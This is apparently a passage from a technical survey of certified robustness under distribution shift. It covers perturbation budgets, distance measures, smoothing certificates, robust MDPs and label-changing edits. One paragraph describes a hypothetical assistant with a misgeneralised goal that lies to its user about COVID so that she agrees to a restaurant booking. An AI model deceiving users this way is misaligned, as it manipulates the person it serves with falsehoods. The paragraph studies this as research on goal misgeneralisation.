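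Knowing that a shift affects the initial state does not settle whether it meets the five conditions, because the initial state includes everything in place when an episode begins. A new background colour can meet all five, but moving the cheese in a mouse's maze changes the correct route. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from a driving simulator in which one method, SRM, lost about 3% of its return under mild changes of weather and lighting and 86% on new road layouts. They assign both kinds of change to the initial state.

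Changes in dynamics often involve quantities with natural units, such as a robot's mass or a floor's friction, so we can define a distance and a budget for them. The correct action may also change. For example, a car has to brake earlier on ice, and a certificate against perturbed observations does not cover this. If the dynamics include other agents who react to the policy, the perturbation set may also grow.

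The conditions suit changes in reward least, because the reward defines the right behaviour and a large change can alter what the agent should do. Small changes are manageable. If the reward at each step changes by at most 0.01, any policy's total over a 100-step episode changes by at most 1, so a developer can subtract 1 from the certified total.

The formula keeps the sets of possible observations and actions fixed, so it can't represent a new tool as a change to any one component. Wibowo and colleagues mention a 2021 scheme by Haider and colleagues that allows the sets of states and actions to change. Performance can still fall when the interface stays the same. In one robotics benchmark, researchers replaced the robot arm but kept the format and meaning of the commands, and all seven learning methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return.

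### Whether robustness carries over between components

A certificate for one component holds the others fixed, so it cannot cover changes in them. Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and their own experiments, that strong performance under one kind of shift, such as noisy observations, does not establish robustness to another, such as altered dynamics.

In a benchmark with a simulated robotic hand, the method PIE-G lost 30% of its success rate under large colour changes and 81% under large changes of camera position. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% and 43%, so the ranking of the two shifts by severity reversed. These percentages are approximate because the researchers estimated the original success rates from published graphs. In a simulated running task, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return by 84% when applied to observations and by 34% when applied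 to actions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the change in ranking, because equal standard deviations need not mean equally severe shifts.

For their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues built a grid world of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes, with five runs for each combination of algorithm and shift. After episode 250 they changed one component:

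- **Initial state:** the agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- **Observation:** the agent's view of nearby cells moved by one cell along both axes.
- **Policy implementation:** the program rounded the numbers from which the agent chose its action.
- **Dynamics:** the obstacles began to move by one cell at each step.
- **Reward:** the rewards for a move, an obstacle and the target went from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1.

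The new rewards still encourage reaching the target, but they change the best way to reach it. The penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 100,000 times the penalty for a move to ten times.

DQN and PPO had different weaknesses. DQN succeeded in about 96% of episodes before the shift. Over the next 150 episodes, it averaged 80% with moving obstacles (a dynamics shift) but only 44% with the displaced view (an observation shift). PPO started at about 73% and averaged 46% with moving obstacles and 76% with the displaced view. A developer who tested only one of these shifts would have preferred the algorithm that did worse on the other.

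The grid world is small, and results varied widely between runs. The agents also kept learning after the shift, whereas a certificate usually concerns a policy that has stopped learning. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate effect of at most two percentage points for each shift, but they measure success as a moving average over 50 episodes, which a single episode cannot change by more than two points. The experiment therefore shows how well the algorithms recover, but little about how a frozen policy would perform.

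Wibowo and colleagues also classified 11 studies of robustness and adaptation. Seven changed the initial state, seven changed the dynamics and one changed the reward; some changed two of these. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The selection was illustrative, not systematic, but it suggests a mismatch between the certificates for agents, which mostly concern perturbed observations, and the shifts tested in studies like these.

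### How the choice of distance decides what counts as small

A developer who wants to measure a shift between whole distributions has several distances to choose from. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new distribution from the old one is

KL = Σ new(x) · log(new(x)/old(x)),

summed over all outcomes x. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Another choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move.

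Suppose a sensor always reads 0 in testing and always reads θ in use, where θ is nonzero. The two distributions have *disjoint supports*, meaning that no reading is possible under both. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is infinite, because the new one gives probability to a reading that had none before. Total variation is 1, its maximum, because the event "the reading is θ" has gone from impossible to certain. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) derives the same three results for a line of points that moves sideways by θ.

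KL and total variation each have the same value here for a drift of 0.1 as for a drift of 10. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) attributes this to their definitions, which use only the probabilities of outcomes, not the distances between outcomes.

The order can also reverse. Suppose half the readings are 0 and half are 100 in testing, but the shares change to 40% and 60% in use. No new reading appears, so KL and total variation are small, but 10% of the probability has to move 100 units.

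| Change in the readings | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move from 0 to 0.1 | infinite | 1 | 0.1 |
| All move from 0 to 10 | infinite | 1 | 10 |
| Share of 100s rises from 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 |

Only the change in shares counts as a bounded perturbation under a KL budget of 0.05, and only the drift to 0.1 counts as one under a Wasserstein budget of 1.

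*Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) describes this as a choice between sets that reweight the original outcomes and sets that let the outcomes change. A KL ball only reweights the outcomes, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that it therefore leaves out too many relevant distributions. Kumar and colleagues likewise consider KL and total variation unsuitable for out-of-distribution data, which they assume does not overlap with the training distribution.

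This is too sweeping for shifts that only change how common each case is. The rise in cats from 10% to 11% of the pictures has an infinite Wasserstein distance but a total variation of only 0.01, so it could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Randomized smoothing connects the two kinds of distance, since its bound ψ is the total variation between the distributions of two inputs after noise is added. Noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the total variation between the readings 0 and 0.1 from 1 to 0.08, but leaves it at almost 1 for the readings 0 and 10.

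### Whether a larger ball or a better distance would help

Any shift between pictures of a fixed size fits inside a large enough ball. Two colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, can differ by at most √49,152, or about 222, in the ℓ2 norm, so a ball of radius 222 around any picture contains all of them. But a classifier certified as invariant over that ball must give every picture the same label. Even in a smaller ball, if one picture has a different correct label from the picture at the centre, an invariant classifier must mislabel at least one of the two.

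Reward certificates weaken in a similar way. An attacker with an unlimited budget can show the agent a blank screen at every step, so the guaranteed reward cannot exceed what the best blind agent would earn.

The same thing happens in finance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes an investor who wants the best result under the worst distribution of returns in a Wasserstein ball around past data. As the radius goes to infinity, the best strategy is to divide the money equally among all assets, regardless of the past data.

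Even a smaller ball can weaken a guarantee. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) calculates a guaranteed level of welfare for a population that differs from the one studied, and the guarantee can only weaken as the radius grows. In its numerical example, a radius of 0.028 was enough to keep the guarantee below the true value, but the theorem required 0.080.

Some shifts fail these conditions for reasons other than size. The red tags now mean "urgent" but look exactly as before, so the robot's pictures fall inside even the smallest ball despite the change in meaning. The refund button is not a message, so no ball of messages can include it, however large.

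A second objection is that a shift may look large or infinite only because the distance was poorly chosen. This is sometimes true, as with the three-number measure of colour shifts. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* restricts changes in a table of loads to a few patterns shared across places and times, which excludes many unrealistic combinations. In both cases, the researchers could say in advance what kind of change they expected.

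A developer can also always invent a distance after the fact, for example by declaring that the old and new meanings of a red tag are zero units apart, which would make the shift fit any budget. But the robot should act differently under the two meanings, so a guarantee that it behaves the same under both would guarantee a mistake under at least one. A useful distance must separate cases that have different right answers, unless a known rule connects them. Designers need to know which cases those are before they can construct such a distance, and researchers have proved that building a distance aligned with a task is in general as hard as solving the task.

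Even a sensible set of distributions may miss the shifts that occur. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies tabular data in which the relation between inputs and the correct label changes. It cites earlier findings that training a model for the worst distribution in a set around the training data was ineffective against real shifts in such data.

### Guarantees that need no budget

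A shift that fails one of the five conditions may still allow a different kind of guarantee. Thams and colleagues give the example of a disease model that uses only the patient's age. Its error rate stays the same under any change in testing policy, however extreme, because the model ignores whether a doctor ordered a test and what the test found. But this discards useful evidence, and the guarantee would fail if the mix of patients' ages or the rates of disease at each age changed.

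Exhaustive testing is another option when the possible cases are few. If a maze has 100 open cells and both the mouse and the maze behave deterministically, a developer can place the cheese in each cell and learn exactly where the mouse fails, without deciding how far apart any two mazes are. Some guarantees are possible even when an opponent responds to the system, since in some games a player can secure a minimum payoff against any opponent.

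## Sensor noise and changed physical conditions

Sensor noise, calibration errors, actuator errors and changes in friction or gravity come closest to meeting all five conditions. But a modest sensor error can correspond to a very large distance between pictures.

### Setting a budget for sensor noise

Suppose a camera takes colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1, and its specified noise is independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and the average squared error per value is 0.05² = 0.0025. The noise therefore has a squared ℓ2 length of about 30.7 and a length of about 5.5. Because the sum has so many independent terms, nearly every noisy picture lies at an ℓ2 distance between 5.4 and 5.7 from the clean one.

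The smoothed classifier described earlier, with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes for one label, had a certified radius of 1.16, about a fifth of this length. To certify a radius of 5.5 with the same σ, the developer would have to show that fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁷ gets a different label, which would take an infeasible number of samples. Raising σ to about 2.4 would also give the required radius, but that much noise would obscure the picture. The gap is wider for an agent whose perturbation budget covers a whole episode, because the combined noise in 100 frames has a length of about 55.

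Switching to the ℓ∞ norm does not solve the problem. In 99% of the noisy pictures, no single value changes by more than about 0.25, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 would cover them. But the same budget can let an attacker erase an object up to 0.5 brighter than its background, by darkening the object by 0.25 and brightening the background by 0.25. The perturbation set then includes pictures that no longer show what the classifier has to recognize.

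### When a probabilistic guarantee suits noise better

Large noise can still be harmless, because it seldom points in the most damaging direction. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies 0.2 from the clean picture, so an attacker can cross it with a change of length 0.2. The camera's noise is almost 28 times as long, but only its component perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. This component has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it must exceed four standard deviations to cross the boundary, which happens in about one picture in 32,000.

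Real decision boundaries are curved, so the developer has to measure the error rate. They can add simulated camera noise to test pictures and count the mistakes. If 10,000 independent trials produce none, the error rate under those conditions is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, however many pixels the pictures have. This guarantee suits noise that has a known distribution and that nobody controls. If an attacker can choose the perturbation, or the developer knows only its range, a worst-case certificate is more appropriate. The tolerable error rate also depends on the use. At 0.03% per frame, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 independent frames is about 26%.

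A calibration error needs separate treatment. If the camera reads every value 0.05 too high, the change also has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, but it points in the same direction in every frame, so averaging successive frames removes much of the random noise but none of the offset. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction by redrawing signal noise at every step but holding a sensor's bias fixed for a whole episode. Because the offset is a single unknown number, a developer can test or certify the model over a range of offsets instead of over all pictures at the same distance.

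### A certificate for a policy that was not deployed

Smoothing can also damage the policy it is meant to protect. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated agents to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent sees a 5-by-5 window with three layers showing obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps.

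An ordinary policy succeeded in 95.8% of trials without interference and 2.5% in the worst of 21 test settings, which included attacks, random noise and the loss of whole layers. Training against attacks, with an extra term that rewards a large certified radius, raised the worst result to 77.5% and kept success without interference at 95.0%. The 2.5% figure is hard to interpret because Ahmed attributes it to a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, yet the ordinary policy still succeeded in 72.5% of trials under a multi-step attack with the same budget, which is usually the harder test.

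The certificate in this study applies to a smoothed policy, which votes over noisy copies of each observation. Smoothing lowered the success rate without attack from 95% to about 65%, so Ahmed deployed the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate, and used the certified radius only as an indicator of how smoothly the policy responds to its inputs.

The proof would also cover only very small changes. The average certified radius was 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm, whereas a sensor that misses one wall changes a value from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. Ahmed obtained radii of up to 0.21 by training policies on states that another policy had visited, but a larger radius did not indicate a better policy, since these policies succeeded less than 60% of the time when deployed without smoothing, even with no attack.

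### Certificates over angles and other parameters

A small movement of the camera can change almost every pixel. In a 64-by-64 picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ2 distance between the original and shifted pictures is 111, the largest possible for two pictures of this size.

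Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, therefore certify over the parameter of a transformation. They write the altered picture as φ(x, α), where α might be a rotation angle, and seek a set S of parameters such that

h(φ(x, α)) = h(x) for every α in S,

where h is the classifier. Their method, also called TSS, uses randomized smoothing but applies random transformations, such as random rotations, in place of independent pixel noise.

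The argument is simple when the random angles are uniform between −σ and σ. Rotating the picture by r before the vote shifts this interval by r. The old and new intervals then differ in a share r/(2σ) of their angles, so the leading label can lose at most that share of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most the same. The leader stays ahead as long as r is below

R = σ(pA − pB),

the radius that Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, use for uniform smoothing. With σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 24° in either direction.

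This derivation assumes that two successive transformations combine exactly into one. Brightness changes meet this assumption as long as no pixel value hits its limit, so adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. But rotating a digital picture requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating it by 10° and then 20° gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30°. TSS samples many angles, bounds how far the picture can change between them, and allows for this error in the certificate.

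TSS certified the correct label for 30.4% of ImageNet photographs under all rotations of up to 30° in either direction. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certificates over the same range for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version with fewer classes.

Certificates now extend to three-dimensional camera movements. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports results for rotations of up to 5° on standard benchmark networks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 69% of cases when the camera rolled about its viewing axis, but only 10% when it tilted up or down and 7% when it turned sideways. It certified none of the traffic-sign cases. Some of those remain undecided because the verifier timed out 178 times, but a driving system could hardly rely on these networks. Airbus and the French aerospace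 laboratory ONERA have released a similar tool that covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, described in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026).

Robustness within a norm ball cannot replace these certificates, because it doesn't guarantee robustness to spatial changes. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy was 53% under ℓ∞ attacks but only 18.5% when the attacker could rotate and shift the picture, compared with 25.9% for an ordinarily trained model. When the attacker combined both kinds of change, accuracy fell to 3.5%. Training on both kinds, separately and together, raised accuracy under the combined attack to 35.3%, which suggests that developers need to include the expected combinations in the perturbation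 set from the start.

### Friction, gravity and robust Markov decision processes

*Robust Markov decision processes* address changes in dynamics, such as friction, which certificates for perturbed observations do not cover. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes an ordinary Markov decision process by its states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The robust version replaces the single P with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 and looks for the policy π that achieves

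max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)],

where J is the expected return.

If a warehouse floor has a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8, 𝒫 contains the transition probabilities for every value in that range. The reward function stays the same, but the best action may change with the friction. The guarantee allows this because it concerns the return and does not require the agent to act identically on every floor. A policy may also use its history, so a robot can slow down after its first skid.

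The calculation is manageable when the set is *(s,a)-rectangular*, meaning that the worst transition probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for any other. The best guaranteed value of a state then satisfies

v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. A program can start with a guess for v and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0. If the set allows 0.1 of the probability to move, the program counts the action as worth 8 instead of 9, before discounting.

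A single friction coefficient does not fit this structure, because it applies in every state at once. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then push a box, and the floor is either slippery or rough throughout. On the slippery floor it climbs the ramp with probability 0.6 and moves the box with probability 0.9. On the rough floor the probabilities are 0.9 for the ramp and 0.6 for the box. Its chance of completing both tasks is 0.54 on either floor. A rectangular set also allows a slippery ramp followed by a rough floor, which lowers the guarantee to 0.36. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this model as protection against an adversary that chooses separately for each state and action. The guarantee is still valid for the real floors, but it is lower than it needs to be.

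Dropping rectangularity makes the general problem much harder. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. If only one or two physical parameters vary, a developer can simulate the policy on a fine grid of their values, but also needs a bound on how quickly the return changes between grid points.

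### How trained agents cope with physical shifts

Neural policies trained with these ideas usually come without a proof of robustness, so researchers have to test it. Chen and colleagues froze 20 trained algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, and ran them under 220 altered conditions. For simulated walking robots, they multiplied gravity, body dimensions or actuator strength by 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at the most severe.

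The robust methods scored higher on average than the others at every level of shift severity, on a scale where 100 marks expert or similarly strong performance. From the mildest shifts to the most severe, both sets of scores fell and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1. Part of the lead came from stronger underlying algorithms. The two groups of robust methods that trained by interacting with a simulator scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher than their own base algorithms, while the groups that learned from fixed data scored between 0.1 points lower and 3.8 points higher than theirs.

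Some robustness carried over from one kind of shift to another. A method trained against perturbed observations performed best under both observation and action shifts, and one trained with randomized physics performed best under changed dynamics and delays. A delay of one or two control steps, at most 16 milliseconds, reduced a hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. Combined shifts were harder. When Chen and colleagues applied several shifts together, both policies they tested scored less than half of what they had originally.

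A policy can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. In a drawer-opening task, researchers tested robot arms in 14 conditions outside the ranges used in training. Two methods performed at about 99.6%, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none. A guarantee on return would not have distinguished them.

Pixel distance was also a poor predictor of how much performance fell. Chen and colleagues tuned π₀.₅, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. By their measure, the strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Performance here means how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, so it may not match the rate of successful insertions.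 Still, a single limit on pixel change for both shifts would either exclude the harmless brightness change or include blur that the model cannot handle.

### Whether robustness carries over to new surroundings

A developer can compute new certificates wherever the model is used, but has to measure how often the model gets the right label with a useful radius there. Alhamoud and colleagues studied this with PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, by training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. For pixel changes, the average certified radius fell by only about 6%. They describe this average as covering correctly classified pictures, so a loss of accuracy might not show up in it.

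Robustness to actual attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, carried over less evenly. A model trained against such attacks had an accuracy under attack of 76.0% on the familiar PACS styles and 56.7% on the new one. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, accuracy under attack fell from 52.9% on familiar locations to 4.0% on new ones. Accuracy without any attack also fell there, from 71.6% to 27.5%, so the model misclassified most of the new photographs even when they were unperturbed.

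The researchers also trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them at a new one. Accuracy under attack fell from 83.3% to 61.0%, and the drop in certified accuracy was four times as large as on PACS. Visual similarity did not predict these changes. Of the four PACS styles, photographs were the least similar to the rest by the researchers' measure, yet robustness carried over to them best. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will stay robust at a new hospital because the images there look like the training images.

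*Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) gives an upper bound on a model's average loss for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The method uses only the model's outputs and works for large language models such as BERT. To apply it to a new hospital, the developer still has to justify that the chosen distance is large enough to include the distribution of that hospital's images.

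### Failed, replaced and inverted sensors

A broken sensor can remove information that the task requires. If a camera goes black, no policy can recover what it would have shown, and a larger bound on noise does not help. It is more useful to bound the number of sensors that fail. With four cameras, a developer can test the policy with all of them working and with each one dark in turn, then add a safe stop for when two or more fail.

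A replacement sensor may keep the old format but use different units. If it reports distances in centimetres instead of metres, every number is 100 times larger. The developer should convert the readings before they reach the policy and reserve the noise budget for the small errors that remain.

Even a reversible change can make an agent fail. Shah and colleagues caused a capability failure by flipping their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down. The flipped observation has the same format and information as the original, but it can be very far from it in any pixel norm.

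A larger perturbation budget would not solve the problem of inverted images. In a view from above, a target near the top of an inverted image can look exactly like a target near the bottom of a normal one. The two cases require opposite moves, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot be right in both. An agent with memory could make a small move and see which way the image shifts, or an engineer could undo the inversion before the agent receives the image.

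## Changes that alter the right answer

An engineer can correct an inverted camera image because the right move still depends only on the target's actual position. Other shifts change the right answer. "Changed semantics" can refer to at least three such shifts, which differ in how much the input changes.

If a warehouse's red tags come to mean "urgent", the right response changes even though the distance between the old and new inputs is zero. Altering a few pixels may turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, which changes the right label although the distance is small. A cue that accompanied the goal throughout training may also stop doing so, as when cheese appears outside its usual corner. The distance can be small or large in this case, and the outcome depends on whether the agent learned to follow the cue or the goal.

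### The same input with a new right answer

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. When Alice asked for a meeting with Bob, it booked a restaurant, and she was satisfied. During the pandemic she makes the same request but would prefer a video call. As with the red tags, the input has not changed, so a certificate would still guarantee a restaurant booking.

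Robustness cannot remove this error. If 70% of identical requests call for a restaurant and 30% for a video call, any assistant that sees only the request and has to pick one will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Making the distance also count changes in the right answer does not help, because the shift is then infinitely large, as it was for Kumar and colleagues' labelled pictures.

The developer can add information to the input, such as the date or the local health rules, so that the two requests look different. They can also allow a response that suits both situations. Shah and colleagues describe the intended assistant as asking Alice whether she wants to meet in person or online.

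Extra information helps only if the assistant has learned to serve Alice's preferences. In a worse version of the example, the assistant has instead learned to arrange meetings in restaurants. It knows that she would prefer a call, but persuades her to go out by falsely telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. Shah and colleagues add that training always leaves many background facts fixed, such as cheap clean water or the absence of a major war. A developer can hardly list all these facts in advance, let alone vary them.

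### When a small change alters the label

The usual defence of bounded perturbations fails when a small change alters the correct label, meaning the label a person would give the input. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's output but not the correct label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for the opposite case, in which the correct label changes but the model's output does not.

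To find such examples, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 numbers that determine the probabilities of the 1,000 classes, and many others that do not affect them. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second photograph but received the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A different search found similar failures in an ordinary network. These changes had no size limit, so the result does not show whether a certified ball contains any such examples.

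Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added the limit. They look for an altered input x* with

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

They also define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognizable member of another class. If a developer certifies a radius larger than ε*(x), the ball of that radius around x contains an input that the model must get wrong. A smaller radius avoids this but may leave out harmless changes. Suppose a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 after a change of length 2, while the same 3 drawn slightly to the left lies at a distance of 4. A radius of 1.5 excludes the 5 but also leaves out the shifted 3, and any radius large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5, which the model must then call a 3.

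*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the error with a synthetic task. A classifier has to determine which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the classifier ignores ten of the coordinates. It still reaches nearly 100% accuracy on test points, because ten coordinates usually contribute little to the radius. Yet changing only those ten can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the classifier's output. For a typical point, a change of length 0.7 is enough.

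### Why a better distance is hard to find

These failures occur because the norm does not match the task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the task if, for every input x, all inputs with the same right answer are closer to x than any input with a different one. Norms on pictures are misaligned. In one photograph, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

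They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could choose one labelled example of each digit and measure how far a new picture is from each example. If the new picture is a 7, alignment guarantees that the example of a 7 is the closest, so the label of the nearest example is always correct. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could create an aligned distance by defining the distance between two pictures as 0 if they get the same label and 1 otherwise.

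The proof concerns perfect alignment over all inputs, so it does not rule out distances that suit a limited kind of change, such as the three-number measure of colour shifts. But a developer who needs a certificate because they do not fully trust their classifier cannot expect to have a perfect distance for certifying it.

### A correct proof with the wrong labels

Tramèr and colleagues studied this problem on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was then the only image dataset on which researchers could make models robust to large bounded perturbations. For 87% of the test pictures, one model from 2019 was certified to give the original picture's correct label after any change with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 0.4. Such a change can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which removes most of the contrast.

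The researchers started with 100 test digits. For each one, a program searched for a training picture of a different digit that resembled it after a small rotation, shift or change of size. The program then changed each pixel of the test picture by up to 0.4 to bring it closer to that training picture. Forty people labelled the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 pictures.

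The certified model gave 96% of the altered pictures their original label, as expected from the proof, but matched the human labels on only about 60%. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. The model matched the human labels on 12% of these, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

The 12% shows that balls of this size contain many pictures with different right answers, so 87% overstates how often the model is right throughout the ball. The proof is mathematically sound, but the chosen budget was a mistake because the original label is not always correct within it. The 12% does not estimate the model's accuracy in use, because the researcher edited each picture to change its label.

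Robust training also made the models worse at detecting changes that alter the right answer. On automatically altered images that people had relabeled, with a perturbation limit of 0.4, an ordinary network matched the new human label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a model designed for robustness, matched it 8% of the time, although it had kept the original label for 60% of digits under conventional attacks of the same size. Every robust model did worse than the ordinary network, including models trained only against small changes.

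### How a robust model can prefer the wrong feature

A model that ignores meaningful changes can still do well on test data if the data seldom contain those changes. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial task. In a simplified version, the right label is the sign of a number x₁, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label in 95% of the data.

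A classifier that uses only x₁ is always right, but a change of just over 0.5 can reverse its answer. One that uses only x₂ is right in 95% of cases, and reversing its answer takes a change of at least 1. A developer who requires robustness to changes of 0.9 would therefore have to choose the second classifier, even though x₂ is only correlated with the right answer.

The same thing can happen in real data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels in a digit. This number should be a poor predictor of whether the digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, and it still has some predictive value after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

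One remedy is to randomize x₂ during training so that it no longer predicts the label. The researchers tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the training digits. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, but those also trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. The developer also has to know which features to randomize.

### Attempts to separate safe from unsafe changes

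Later work has tried to replace the ball with a set that fits the task better. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a change safe if it preserves the correct label and unsafe if it does not. They measure the threat of a change δ to a picture x by

the largest value of max(δ · u, 0)/g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

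A direction u of length 1 is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and g(x, u) is the distance at which the label changes. The dot product δ · u measures how much of the change δ points in that direction. Suppose there is one unsafe direction and the label changes after 2 units. A change of 1 unit in that direction has a threat of 0.5, while a change of 10 units at right angles to it has a threat of 0. Under the ℓ2 norm, the harmless change is ten times larger.

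The exact measure requires the correct label of every possible picture, so it has the same difficulty as an aligned distance. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training data. For each picture, they take the directions towards 50 sample pictures from each of the other classes and assume the label changes halfway to each one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this gives 49,950 directions per picture.

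They tested the estimate on 150 kinds and strengths of corruption, including blur, fog and compression, each applied to 5,000 photographs. A single limit on the threat allowed most of these corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes, which no limit on the ℓ∞ norm could do. A neural network trained on human judgements of similarity separated the corruptions from the unsafe changes about as well, but attackers can fool measures of this type.

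The test was easier than the one with hand-edited digits. Its unsafe changes turned one photograph into a completely different one from another class, so the test did not show whether the measure would detect a minimal edit that changes the label.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead starts with changes that should be harmless. A model G(x, δ) alters one aspect of a picture, such as the amount of snow, and the developer trains the classifier on the results. This allows large changes in pixels, but the developer still has to assume that G preserves the label, which is false if the generated snow completely hides a road sign.

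### Familiar questions with a small edit

The same error occurs in text. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them. This takes seven crossings, but only one if the boat has room for all three. The two versions differ by a single word, so a certificate that covers one-word edits would guarantee the same answer to both.

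*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that keep the form of the original but change the answer. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the standard solution where it no longer applied. Instructions to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. Among five open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most correct answers (74) and Mistral 7B the fewest (33).

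The models may have treated the edits as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to intend. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this by adding a prompt designed to stop models from correcting the problem. Scores on modified school-level problems were still more than 45% lower on average than on the originals. The prompt also made some models too strict. When asked whether a game was fair, they disputed the meaning of "fair".

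These results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, because the commercial models in the puzzle study came out between October 2024 and May 2025 and later models reason far better. The studies still show that stability can be a fault, since the models failed by giving the same answer when they should have changed it.

### How a cue can replace a goal

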